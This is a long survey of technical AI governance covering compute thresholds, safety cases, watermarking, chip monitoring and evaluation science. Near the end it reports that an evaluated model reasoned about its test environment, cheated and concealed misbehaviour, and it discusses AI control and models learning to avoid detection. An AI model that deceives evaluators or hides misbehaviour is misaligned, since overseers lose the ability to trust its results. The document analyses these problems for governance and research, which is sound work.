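Rahman and Tajdari credit no problem list in their introduction or survey of related work. They trace the need for workload classification to earlier proposals for rules on training, including Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper on monitoring compute and a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues on verifying international agreements. Reuel and colleagues also cite Shavit in their list's entry on workload classification. The list and the later experiments therefore both seem to draw on Shavit's paper, and Rahman and Tajdari could probably have found the question without the list.

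None of the four experimenters is among the list's 33 authors, so their papers count as work by outsiders. But the two groups are connected. Gabriel Kulp co-wrote the 2025 verification report with Baker and Lennart Heim, who had both signed the list. Ideas in a group this small can spread through conversation or joint work, which a count of formal credits would miss. A count of all citations would overstate the list's influence, because it would include every paper that mentions the list in passing.

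It is harder to say whether a parent field would have posed the question alone. Computer security researchers had already used hardware counters to detect secret cryptocurrency mining, and others had shown that the magnetic field around a chip's power cable can reveal the structure of a neural network. Engineers who plan energy use had found that training and inference draw power differently. The newer experiments borrow from this work, including its standard classifiers. They add a regulator who wants to know whether a chip is training a model, and an operator who has a reason to hide it. Security researchers had little reason to study that situation until people began to propose rules on training.

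This is reasonable evidence for a pidgin, in which a policy concern gives existing technical methods a new task. It doesn't show that anyone uses the list to decide what to work on. Two papers on one problem are too few to show how many researchers have started from the other 37 areas, and workload classification may be unusually easy to take up, since Gargiulo and Kulp needed only one chip for their experiment. Ziosi and colleagues give the list the clearest credit here, having borrowed its approach of setting out open problems and then written their own.

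### The charge of techno-solutionism

One objection to lists of technical problems is that the people who write them mistake political questions for engineering ones. Critics call this techno-solutionism, the reliance on technical fixes for social problems that often depend on values. They argue that it can bypass democratic oversight and create new problems that need fixing. For instance, a reliable workload classifier would help a government enforce a limit on training, but it wouldn't help settle who should set the limit or who would oversee the government.

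Reuel and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that solving every problem on their list would not solve AI governance, and that many of the tools they discuss are speculative and may never work. Some of the aims conflict. Giving outsiders broad access to a model can make it harder to secure, for example, and somebody would still have to choose between access and security. Other problems, such as how to include the countries that AI affects in international decisions about it, may need mainly non-technical answers. Reuel and colleagues want technical work to serve "sociotechnical and political solutions", and argue only that progress on it would, on balance, make governance more robust.

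This answers the accusation of promising too much, but it is less convincing on the question of what gets attention. The list leaves the internal processes of organisations out of its targets because the challenges there are mostly non-technical, and a funder who chose projects only from the list would leave them out too. Ziosi and colleagues include some of these matters, asking for instance how companies can involve affected people in planning in ways that change what the companies do. They also report a related criticism of attempts to build AI systems that balance competing human values. Critics call this "pluralism washing", because a technical method for combining opinions can leave the underlying inequalities of power unchanged.

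## The shared vocabulary, from compute thresholds to safety cases

Engineers and officials who work on AI now share many terms. They have worked hardest to agree on what "compute threshold" covers.

### Six operations per parameter per token

The calculation behind the threshold is older than the rules. For a large language model in which every parameter works on every piece of text, engineers estimate the training compute as

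C ≈ 6ND

Here C is in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the words and fragments of words it learns from). For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four.

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is just above 10²⁵, the threshold beyond which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The provider would have to evaluate the model for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The model would still be well below the 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked US executive order. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a guide to workshop papers from the Machine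 Intelligence Research Institute, still gives 10²⁶ as the highest threshold in current regulation.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula, with P for parameters, and cite a 2020 machine learning paper for it. Under the guidelines, companies can instead estimate compute from their hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. One of the Commission's examples uses H100 chips, with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, at 50 per cent utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 of them would train the hypothetical model in about 28 days.

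### What counts as training

The two formulas are sufficient for an engineer who only needs to book enough chips, but they don't specify which operations to count. A company that may be fined, as has been possible in the EU since August 2026, also needs to know that.

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a company has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best ten, it should count the computation used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. It does not have to count the computation used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, since such data may be impossible to tell from other public data. It can also leave out evaluations, red teaming, and failed experiments that taught its staff something but added nothing to the model.

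Some of these choices look like compromises. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Much of the small model's ability comes from the computation used to train the larger one, yet the Commission does not count that computation. It also counts every operation equally, whatever the numerical precision, although an operation on 8-bit numbers uses far fewer resources than one on 32-bit numbers.

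Even "training compute" has two meanings in the guidelines. In deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, it means the cumulative total just described. For other general-purpose models, it covers only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters, so generating those 100 answers would presumably not count.

The Commission allows an error of 30 per cent of the reported figure, which is generous near the threshold. A company that honestly estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used 1.17 × 10²⁵ and be over the threshold without knowing it. But the Commission wants the first estimate before the main training run starts, when nobody has a precise figure, and it expects companies below the threshold to keep counting their compute.

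Engineers had never needed to settle who is responsible for a model after fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further. When the original developer does it, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the computation to its total. When someone else does it, they may become a new provider with their own duties. The Commission set the threshold for this at one third of the original training compute. For the hypothetical model, that is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or nearly 7 trillion further tokens, far more than most businesses would use to adapt a model. In its guidelines, the Commission explains that the test is relative because the same data takes more compute to run through a bigger model. It justifies the one-third fraction only by saying that it expects a model changed this much to be significantly different.

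Under these rules, an engineer and an official given the same records of a training run should reach roughly the same total, even if the engineer thinks the threshold pointless. The rules also came out of the kind of exchange that Bucknall describes, since the Commission held a public consultation and took advice from a pool of experts. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the texts, shows that the consultation draft suggested 10²² FLOP as the lower threshold, above which a model would count as general-purpose. The final figure is 10²³, because the Commission decided that several of its original examples were non-commercial research models and so unrepresentative. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used the higher amount, and another 126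 that might have.

### A loose proxy that is easy to measure

The main criticism of the threshold is that training compute tracks risk only loosely. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and its own examples support this. It chose 10²³ FLOP as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a lot of training data, but one of its eight examples has 3.8 billion parameters and used less compute than that, while another has 600 million and used more. The guidelines also describe models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that don't count as general-purpose because they can only transcribe speech or play chess.

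A dangerous model could fall below the upper threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capabilities with less training compute than the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model answers. Neither the EU Act nor the revoked US order attached any duty to computation used for answering. MIRI notes that developers could also spread a training run over clusters too small for regulators to track. Others think the EU's threshold is too low. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically, in which case the presumption would no longer apply to the hypothetical model.

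Defenders reply that a company can estimate its training compute early and with little effort from the planned sizes of the model and dataset, whereas it can't test capabilities until there is a model to test. Even *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a lobbying paper that criticises the guidelines, accepts compute "for now". It argues that companies will have to track compute anyway, for instance to work out energy use, and that the volume of data is a much less reliable guide. The lobbyists wanted a capability test as an option, but conceded that benchmarks go out of date too quickly to give legal certainty.

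This is a good defence of a first filter. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact warrant it. So the threshold mostly determines which providers have to answer questions first. The defence is weaker for the threshold's exact position, which the Commission must adjust when technology changes, according to its *General FAQ*. An engineer can work out how many FLOP a model took, but not where the threshold should be from that figure alone.

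### Safety cases

A provider that contests the presumption is making something close to what safety engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The term is much older than AI governance. Britain has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, following the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. The operator writes the case, and a regulator decides whether to accept it.

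A safety case for an AI model might start from the claim that releasing the model won't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. The writer then splits this into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. One such claim might be that the model failed at the tasks such an attack requires, and another that the testers tried hard enough to bring out its abilities.

The UK's AI Security Institute has used the term "safety case" largely for research. In 2025 its researchers helped to write sketches of safety cases that nobody could yet complete. One relied on AI control, meaning measures that should prevent harm even if a model tries to cause it, and another on training models through debate. Writing out the whole argument exposes the steps that have no evidence, so researchers can work on those, but nobody could justify a release with a sketch like this.

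Companies use safety cases when making decisions about their products. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the company's critical capability levels. Anthropic's scaling policy at the time called for something similar, an "affirmative case" that the company had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals in models above a certain capability level.

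AI developers have kept the form of the argument, but the reviewer is different. The offshore regulator can reject a safety case and keep the platform from operating. A developer that reviews its own case may be just as strict, but an outsider who finds the argument weak has no power to reject it.

Under the EU procedure for contesting a model's systemic-risk classification, an outside judge, the European Commission, assesses the provider's argument, but that argument is narrower than a safety case. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission does not accept mitigations, planned or already in place, as grounds for removing a model from the category. Mitigations count only later, towards the duty to reduce the risks, whereas in an ordinary safety case they would be central to the argument from the start.

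"Safety case" therefore works less well than "compute threshold" as a shared term. A researcher at the institute and a manager at a company can both ask for a safety case and expect different documents, as with one of Star and Griesemer's boundary objects. They still share more than the term, because they agree on how the argument should be built.

### Watermarks

Bucknall chose watermarking as his example of policy getting ahead of the available techniques, and some arithmetic shows why text is the hard case. In one well-known method, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the software nudges the model towards one of them. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would come from the favoured half, give or take 7. If a passage contains 140, it is probably watermarked, because chance alone would very rarely produce that many.

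If someone without the key rewords half of that passage, the 100 unchanged words still include about 70 favoured ones and the new words include about 50, so the count falls to 120, which is still suspicious but less so. Rewording three quarters lowers the count to 110, which ordinary writing reaches nearly one time in ten. A detector that flagged every passage with a count of 110 or more would therefore wrongly flag many human authors.

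Legislators acted before there was a solution. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form that makes them detectable. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date, certain systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply.

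In June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice* (2026) reports that, according to the code, no single technique can yet fully meet those requirements. Signatories must therefore combine at least two layers where necessary, such as a watermark and metadata (descriptive information attached to a file). The independent experts who drafted the code first asked for several layers everywhere. The National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* (2026) explains that the final version requires only one layer for free-form text that can't carry metadata. Forensic detection became optional because the methods are still immature.

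So the code requires the least for plain text, where a mark is probably easiest to remove. This is a sensible concession to what engineers can do, but it also confirms Bucknall's complaint, since the legal duty came first and the experts then had to find a procedure that companies could follow. Signing the code doesn't guarantee compliance either, because the authorities still decide whether a company has met the law's requirements (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*).

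Policymakers now say the purpose of watermarks is to keep synthetic content from deceiving people or eroding trust in public information. Watermarks can help when the people who make and share the content leave them in place, but they do much less against a propagandist who removes them or uses a model that never added any.

Some companies have gone further than the law required. Anthropic signed the code and began marking the output of its Claude models worldwide in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts have rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse. That removes one objection to watermarks, but it doesn't show whether they survive rewording.

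### Who supplied the words

Some linguists argue that when groups of unequal standing form a contact language, the weaker group often supplies the syntax and the stronger group the words. Galison suspects that something similar happened in the wartime radar work, where the engineers contributed ways of calculating and the more prestigious physicists contributed the terms.

The vocabulary of the compute threshold comes from both policy and machine learning. "Systemic risk" and "provider" are legal terms, while engineers supplied "parameter", "token" and "FLOP", along with the formula 6ND. The Commission, with technical advice, issued the procedural rules on what to count, how large an error to allow and who is responsible for a fine-tuned model. This division only partly fits the expectation that officials, if their power to impose fines makes them the stronger group, would supply the nouns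 and machine learning the calculations.

Watermarking fits the idea of an exchange better, since the law set out the qualities of a good mark and left engineers to work out how to produce one. But "watermark" was an engineering term before officials adopted it. The safety case doesn't fit at all, because its name and form of argument both came from safety engineering, which is separate from both machine learning and policy.

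It isn't obvious that officials are the stronger group, either. The Commission can fine a company, but it depends on that company for the figures on how its model was trained. Anyone who looks at the words before deciding which side is weaker can make the pattern fit almost any case. Galison says only that the pattern is suggestive, and he thinks it is more useful to ask what each side contributed.

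Officials wrote many of the rules for applying the compute threshold. A newcomer can now learn to count training compute for legal purposes by working through the eight examples in the Commission's annex, and a regulator will check the answer. This is closer to how a profession teaches its terms than to how a research field does. The process is still at an early stage because the guidelines aren't binding and, as the European Parliament notes, the Commission had not requested formal standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

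## Hardware mechanisms and the monitoring of computing power

A compute threshold or a workload classifier is of little use to a regulator who can't find the chips or trust their readings. Engineers design hardware-enabled mechanisms to solve both problems.

Chips interest regulators because they are easier to count than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm and send it abroad, but a chip is a physical object that can only be in one place. Few companies can make the best chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) name NVIDIA, which designs them, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that manufacturers need. As of 2023, they report, high-end data-centre chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced, so a rule could cover them without affecting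 ordinary computers. These chips are also expensive, and a leading developer typically trains on more than 100,000 of them, a number that is hard to hide.

This concentration may not last, because Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have started designing their own chips. A mechanism that works only on NVIDIA chips would not cover the whole market.

### Shavit's plan for catching a secret training run

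Three years after Brundage and colleagues recommended security features for AI chips, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) worked out how a whole monitoring system might use them. The system is meant to let a regulator or a foreign government check whether a chip owner has broken a rule on training. Shavit assumes the owner may cheat, but only if it can still appear to comply.

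Governments start with a register of who owns each data-centre chip. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the necessary quality, so officials could count the chips at the factory and track each one to its buyer.

While a chip is running, its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) interrupts the work at random moments. It copies the part of the model's weights, or parameters, that is in the chip's memory and saves the copy in the owner's storage. The firmware also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and keeps it where the owner can't alter it.

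The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later choose chips at random from the directory, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner must produce a transcript that explains it. The inspectors test the transcript by re-running short stretches of training on computers that both sides trust, without seeing the data themselves. A genuine transcript shows how much compute the owner used and what kind of data went in.

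The inspectors don't have to visit every chip. Suppose that an illegal run lasts a year, and that a randomly chosen chip has a probability q of holding evidence of it. The chance that n inspections all miss the evidence is (1 − q)ⁿ, so to catch the run with probability p they need

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

In one of Shavit's examples, an owner has 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and the limit on a training run is about 10²⁵ FLOP. Only weights recorded after a run has passed the limit are incriminating, so he considers runs at least twice the limit. The second 10²⁵ FLOP, spread over a year, would occupy 314 of the chips at full speed. If a chip records its weights every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those 314 will have done so within a given month. This makes q about 0.00314 × 0.95, or 0.003, and a 90 per cent chance of detection requires 771 inspections a year. A limit at the size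 of GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would require 24,300.

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

He presented this as a design with open problems. The firmware could not reliably distinguish training from other workloads, such as climate modelling. Researchers had already fooled the existing methods for proving that a transcript was genuine, and nobody had a secure one. The system also leaves out small training runs and many chips sold before it starts.

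Engineers have since built several parts of what Shavit proposed. Chips that can sign reports about themselves are on sale, NVIDIA offers a service that checks where its customers' chips are, and researchers have trained classifiers to recognise training. Work on recording weights has progressed less. Two years after Shavit's paper, O'Gara and colleagues still described training transcripts as a concept, and NVIDIA's monitoring software collects only data on the machines' state.

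### Locating a chip by signal delay

To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code unique to that chip, and sends it back while the server times the round trip. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km/s. It has to cover the distance twice, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that

distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,000 km

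The true distance is usually much less than this bound, because cables take detours and both the network and the chip need time to respond. These delays make the chip seem farther away than it is. If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out a chip in mainland China, since even Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. A cautious regulator could instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km/s, which would raise the bound to 1,500 km and still exclude Hainan.

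Every extra millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the chip's possible distance from the server, so checking which side of a border a data centre is on requires a server close by. With several servers, the regulator can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. Some researchers try to narrow this area by estimating how delay relates to distance on real networks. Their estimates are tighter than the physical bound but less reliable, because an unusually fast connection makes a chip look closer than it is. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how accurate the method can be in and around countries subject to export controls.

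A slow reply is inconclusive. A regulator could treat it as a failure, but that would penalise honest owners with poor connections, and a data centre that stays off the internet for security couldn't reply at all. The test locates the private key rather than the chip, so it only works if the owner can't read the key and copy it to another device.

### Attestation and whom to trust

Attestation uses the same kind of key to let a chip report on its own condition. The manufacturer puts a private key in the chip and certifies the matching public key, which anyone may have. The chip computes hashes of its firmware and settings, known as measurements. When a verifier sends a new random number, the chip returns the measurements with

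signature = Sign(private key; measurements, random number)

The verifier uses the public key to confirm that this chip signed these measurements. The random number shows that the report is not a copy of an old one. The verifier then compares the measurements with those of approved firmware, and any change to the firmware should cause a mismatch.

NVIDIA includes attestation in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre chips. The check runs daily or on demand. A program on the customer's server collects the signed measurements and sends them to NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares them with reference values from when NVIDIA built the firmware and returns a pass or fail.

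Anyone who relies on that result has to trust that the key has stayed secret and that the measuring code works accurately. They also have to trust NVIDIA, which certifies the key, writes the firmware, supplies the reference values and judges the result. Intel offers a service that combines evidence from a server's main processor and its NVIDIA chip, but it sends the NVIDIA chip's evidence to NVIDIA to check, so users still depend on NVIDIA. This is probably good enough for a cloud customer, but a government that suspects NVIDIA of working with Washington would want more assurance.

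Shavit suggests using open-source designs for the component that holds the keys, so that rival states could look for back doors. According to him, NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Microsoft had agreed to use one such design, Caliptra. Other states would still need some assurance that the factory had followed the published design.

Passing a firmware check also doesn't show what the chip is computing. A chip with approved firmware can be used to train a forbidden model as easily as to forecast the weather, so enforcing a rule on training requires another source of evidence.

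### Recognising training by telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which works from readings such as power draw, is one candidate. Of the 1,404 runs in its dataset, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video processing and physics simulations. The classifier is a random forest in which 400 decision trees vote on each 30-second stretch of readings. They tested it only on runs it had not learned from. It correctly identified 98.9 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of everything else. It was at least 99.4 per cent accurate on a model of chip missing from its learning data.

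An error rate of 3.1 per cent matters more when training is rare. Suppose a data centre may only run finished models, and ten of its next 1,000 jobs are secretly training. The classifier would catch about ten and also flag about 30 permitted jobs, so three out of four alarms would be false. A regulator could accept that if the next step were simply to question the operator, but probably not if it were a raid. Rahman and Tajdari also note that users can adjust how readily the classifier raises an alarm.

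The classifier averaged 95.2 per cent against disguises it had not encountered before. In the hardest tests, where the people hiding the training had studied the classifier, it caught between 43 and 87 per cent of disguised runs. But when training used several chips, it detected at least 99.6 per cent. This case matters more because developers of large models always use many chips.

But the largest test used eight chips, and the 1,404 runs took 117 chip-hours, or about five chip-minutes each. A real run on 100,000 chips lasts for weeks. Its size and length may well make it easier to spot, but these experiments can't confirm that.

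The results also assume that the readings have not been falsified. Rahman and Tajdari want a tamper-resistant way to read the measurements, a signature on the data in transit, and attestation of the monitoring program. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) tries to avoid relying on trusted readings by using signals from a chip's timing and memory behaviour that don't depend on the vendor's counters or firmware. So far these signals provide only statistical indications that a chip is busy, which is less than a regulator needs to know.

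### Training spread over many sites

All these methods work only on chips that the regulator knows about. Developers usually train a large model on one cluster with fast internal connections, but they are learning to link separate clusters. In another 2026 paper, which MIRI summarises, Rahman simulated such distributed training using results from published experiments. He found that it could produce models above every existing or proposed compute threshold on hardware that doesn't trigger monitoring. The cost would be unattractive but not prohibitive for someone determined to build a frontier model. The cost in practice could differ from the simulation, but the result weakens the case for any scheme that relies on a threshold alone.

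Rahman proposes chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware. These would help a regulator find hidden chips, or people who know about them, without first measuring a training run. O'Gara and colleagues similarly expect distributed training to weaken workload checks and limits on cluster size most, and location checks less.

The US Senate has passed a bill under which whistleblowers who report illegal chip exports could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would presumably not reward an engineer who reported secret training on legally bought chips.

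### When the owner is the attacker

Much hardware security protects a device's user from outsiders. A monitoring mechanism also has to withstand the user, who has physical access to the chip and may gain a commercial or military advantage from defeating the mechanism. O'Gara and colleagues treat physical tampering as a central unsolved problem and doubt that existing components, designed for other threats, are strong enough.

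Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see that someone has interfered with it, whereas tamper-proof hardware is hardware that no relevant attacker could defeat. Shavit's plan mostly needs tamper-evident hardware, because inspectors visit. An agreement that relied entirely on remote reports would need something closer to tamper-proof hardware.

Much of the research on protective enclosures concerns smart cards and other devices that use little power. An AI chip uses hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to release heat while still keeping tools out. Technicians must also be able to replace broken parts. If an enclosure erases its keys when it detects an intrusion, a false alarm could interrupt training. A data centre with 10,000 such enclosures would have nearly three false alarms a day if each enclosure gave one every ten years.

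Sensors also stop working when the power is off, for example while a chip is in transit. One alternative derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences in the enclosure, so that damaging the enclosure destroys the key without a battery. Nobody knows yet how well such ideas suit AI chips, and testing them is difficult without the chip designers' cooperation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest testing them first on reprogrammable chips as stand-ins.

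### Surveillance and cost

In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which gave government agencies a way into encrypted phone calls. It was never widely used, partly because of privacy concerns and partly because of weaknesses in the technology. Critics can fairly ask why a reporting function in AI chips would be different. As Reuel and colleagues warned, a government could turn it against legitimate users, and so could anyone who broke into the system.

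O'Gara and colleagues reply that governments should monitor only large systems of high-performance chips, which hardly any individuals own. They add that authoritarian states already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so monitoring chips might add little to their power. Telemetry gives some further protection because it keeps a model's weights and data private. But it shows when a company is training a model, and companies that fear this information will leak to their competitors might race harder. Armed forces would be especially reluctant to share it.

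Limits on a monitoring system can also change. NVIDIA first described its monitoring software as an "opt-in, customer-installed service", and TechSpot reported the company's assurance that the software can't disable a chip. That assurance may still hold, but in November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require some foreign customers to use the software.

Shavit thought that owners would accept losing 1 per cent of their computing time much more readily than 20 per cent. Collecting the readings for Rahman and Tajdari's method doesn't measurably slow the chip, whereas a more detailed method that they cite makes the work take at least 13 times as long. New hardware features are slower to introduce, since a redesign can take years while manufacturers go on selling chips without them. O'Gara and colleagues think these features may add a small percentage to an already high price, but give no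 estimate.

Compliance can also be a burden. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) reports that a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which supplies NVIDIA hardware in Malaysia, complained that new export rules added "an entirely new layer of compliance" for customers who had already passed background checks. But he said he would gladly install the monitoring software if it helped his customers get approval.

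### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

American legislators want to know where chips are, mainly to keep them out of China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters secure advanced chips against diversion. A House committee says the bill would require location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

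The text of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition of a security mechanism, which may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would choose among these and have a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners can prepare for periodic inspections and wants random ones. Shavit's arithmetic supports her point, because it holds only if owners can't predict which chips inspectors will choose.

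That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing and NVIDIA did not comment.

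On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (newer firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify where their chips are, which makes Foster's account more plausible. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed it.

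NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from server telemetry and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA says the system covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one leading developer uses to train a model. The company has not announced when overseas cloud providers will have to use the system or exactly how audits will check locations (TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). It plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed penalties (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

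Attestation is available only on NVIDIA's two newest generations of chips. The H200, the most advanced chip that the US had allowed the company to sell to China, is from an older generation. A location check also can't detect when a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, because the chip doesn't move. The Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access in November.

### Borrowed and new methods

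Most of the techniques used on chips come from elsewhere, so they don't help technical AI governance qualify as a new field on the test of methods.

| Method | Earlier use | What governance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Protecting data on rented computers | A regulator as the verifier |
| Location by signal delay | Finding devices on the internet | A signing key in each AI chip |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Smart cards and security modules | Much more heat, and an owner with a strong motive |
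| Licences that unlock a chip | Intel's sale of extra chip functions | A regulator who issues them for a set amount of computation |
| Telemetry classification | Detecting secret cryptocurrency mining | The task of recognising disguised training |
| Weight records and transcripts | Proving who trained a model | Proof that an owner has declared its training runs |
| Fixed groups of chips | None that O'Gara and colleagues name | A limit on the size of training clusters |

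Technical AI governance has taken attestation and delay measurement almost unchanged from other fields, and companies would have developed attestation anyway. NVIDIA markets Fleet Intelligence mainly as a way to find faults and save power. Export controls gave the company a reason to make some customers use it, but the engineering already existed. Ordinary hardware security could easily absorb this part of the work.

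The last two methods in the table were developed to meet governance needs. Shavit borrowed from a technique called proof-of-learning but had to change the problem. The original technique guards against an impostor who tries to claim someone else's model without having its training records, whereas the cheat in Shavit's version has the true records and may spend more than the original training cost to forge others. The other method, the fixed group, lets chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside, a restriction that an ordinary customer would have no reason to want. O'Gara and colleagues discuss both methods as proposals, so neither yet counts as one that other teams have reused.

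Telemetry classification is closer to becoming a shared method. Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Saleh K. have all built ways to tell from outside how someone is using a chip, but they rely on different signals, and none has adopted another's method. Rahman and Tajdari have published their classifier and invited other researchers to try to defeat it. If another team defeated it and then improved it, technical AI governance would have a hardware method of its own that outsiders had reused.

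## Evaluation science: measuring what AI systems can do

METR, a research non-profit, measures what an AI system can do by the length of the tasks it can complete, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has applied the same method to hacking. To get such a figure, evaluators decide which property to measure, build tasks that depend on it, and try to get the model to perform at its best. They then score the attempts, estimate the uncertainty and connect the result to a decision.

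Few of these steps had agreed rules in January 2024, when Apollo Research, which focuses on AI alignment, published *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’*. Apollo wrote that evaluations were "much more an art than a science", and Reuel and colleagues used nearly the same words six months later. Apollo cited an experiment in which the formatting of a prompt alone changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It compared evaluation to early aviation, when pioneers were mainly trying to get planes to fly reliably, and hoped that evaluation would reach the stage aviation reached in the 1960s, when statistical analysis began to support enforceable safety standards.

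The newsletter *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) praised Apollo's call but commented on history and "reinventing the wheel". Apollo had itself recommended learning from older disciplines, and evaluators have since borrowed a great deal from them.

### Choosing the construct

In psychology, a construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or mathematical ability. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect that property and not something else. A maths exam with long written questions may partly measure reading ability. Similarly, a model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill or because it misinterpreted the instructions for submitting its answer.

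Apollo's example is a test for violent language. A researcher who collects the most obvious violent phrases may measure only those and miss subtler threats. Apollo suggested borrowing red-teaming from computer security and applying it to the definition to find cases the definition gets wrong.

An AI system may also recognise that it is being tested, a problem that is unusual in engineering tests. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The company's cars switched to a cleaner mode under laboratory conditions, so the laboratory's readings were accurate but did not reflect emissions on American roads, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

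METR (2026) noticed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment during tests. The model also cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught this, because OpenAI would then probably catch worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators therefore can't always take a drop in observed misbehaviour as evidence that a model is safer.

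### Task length in human hours

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out a script from four file names, take seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, or an expert's estimate if no attempt succeeded.

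AI systems then attempted each task about eight times. For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

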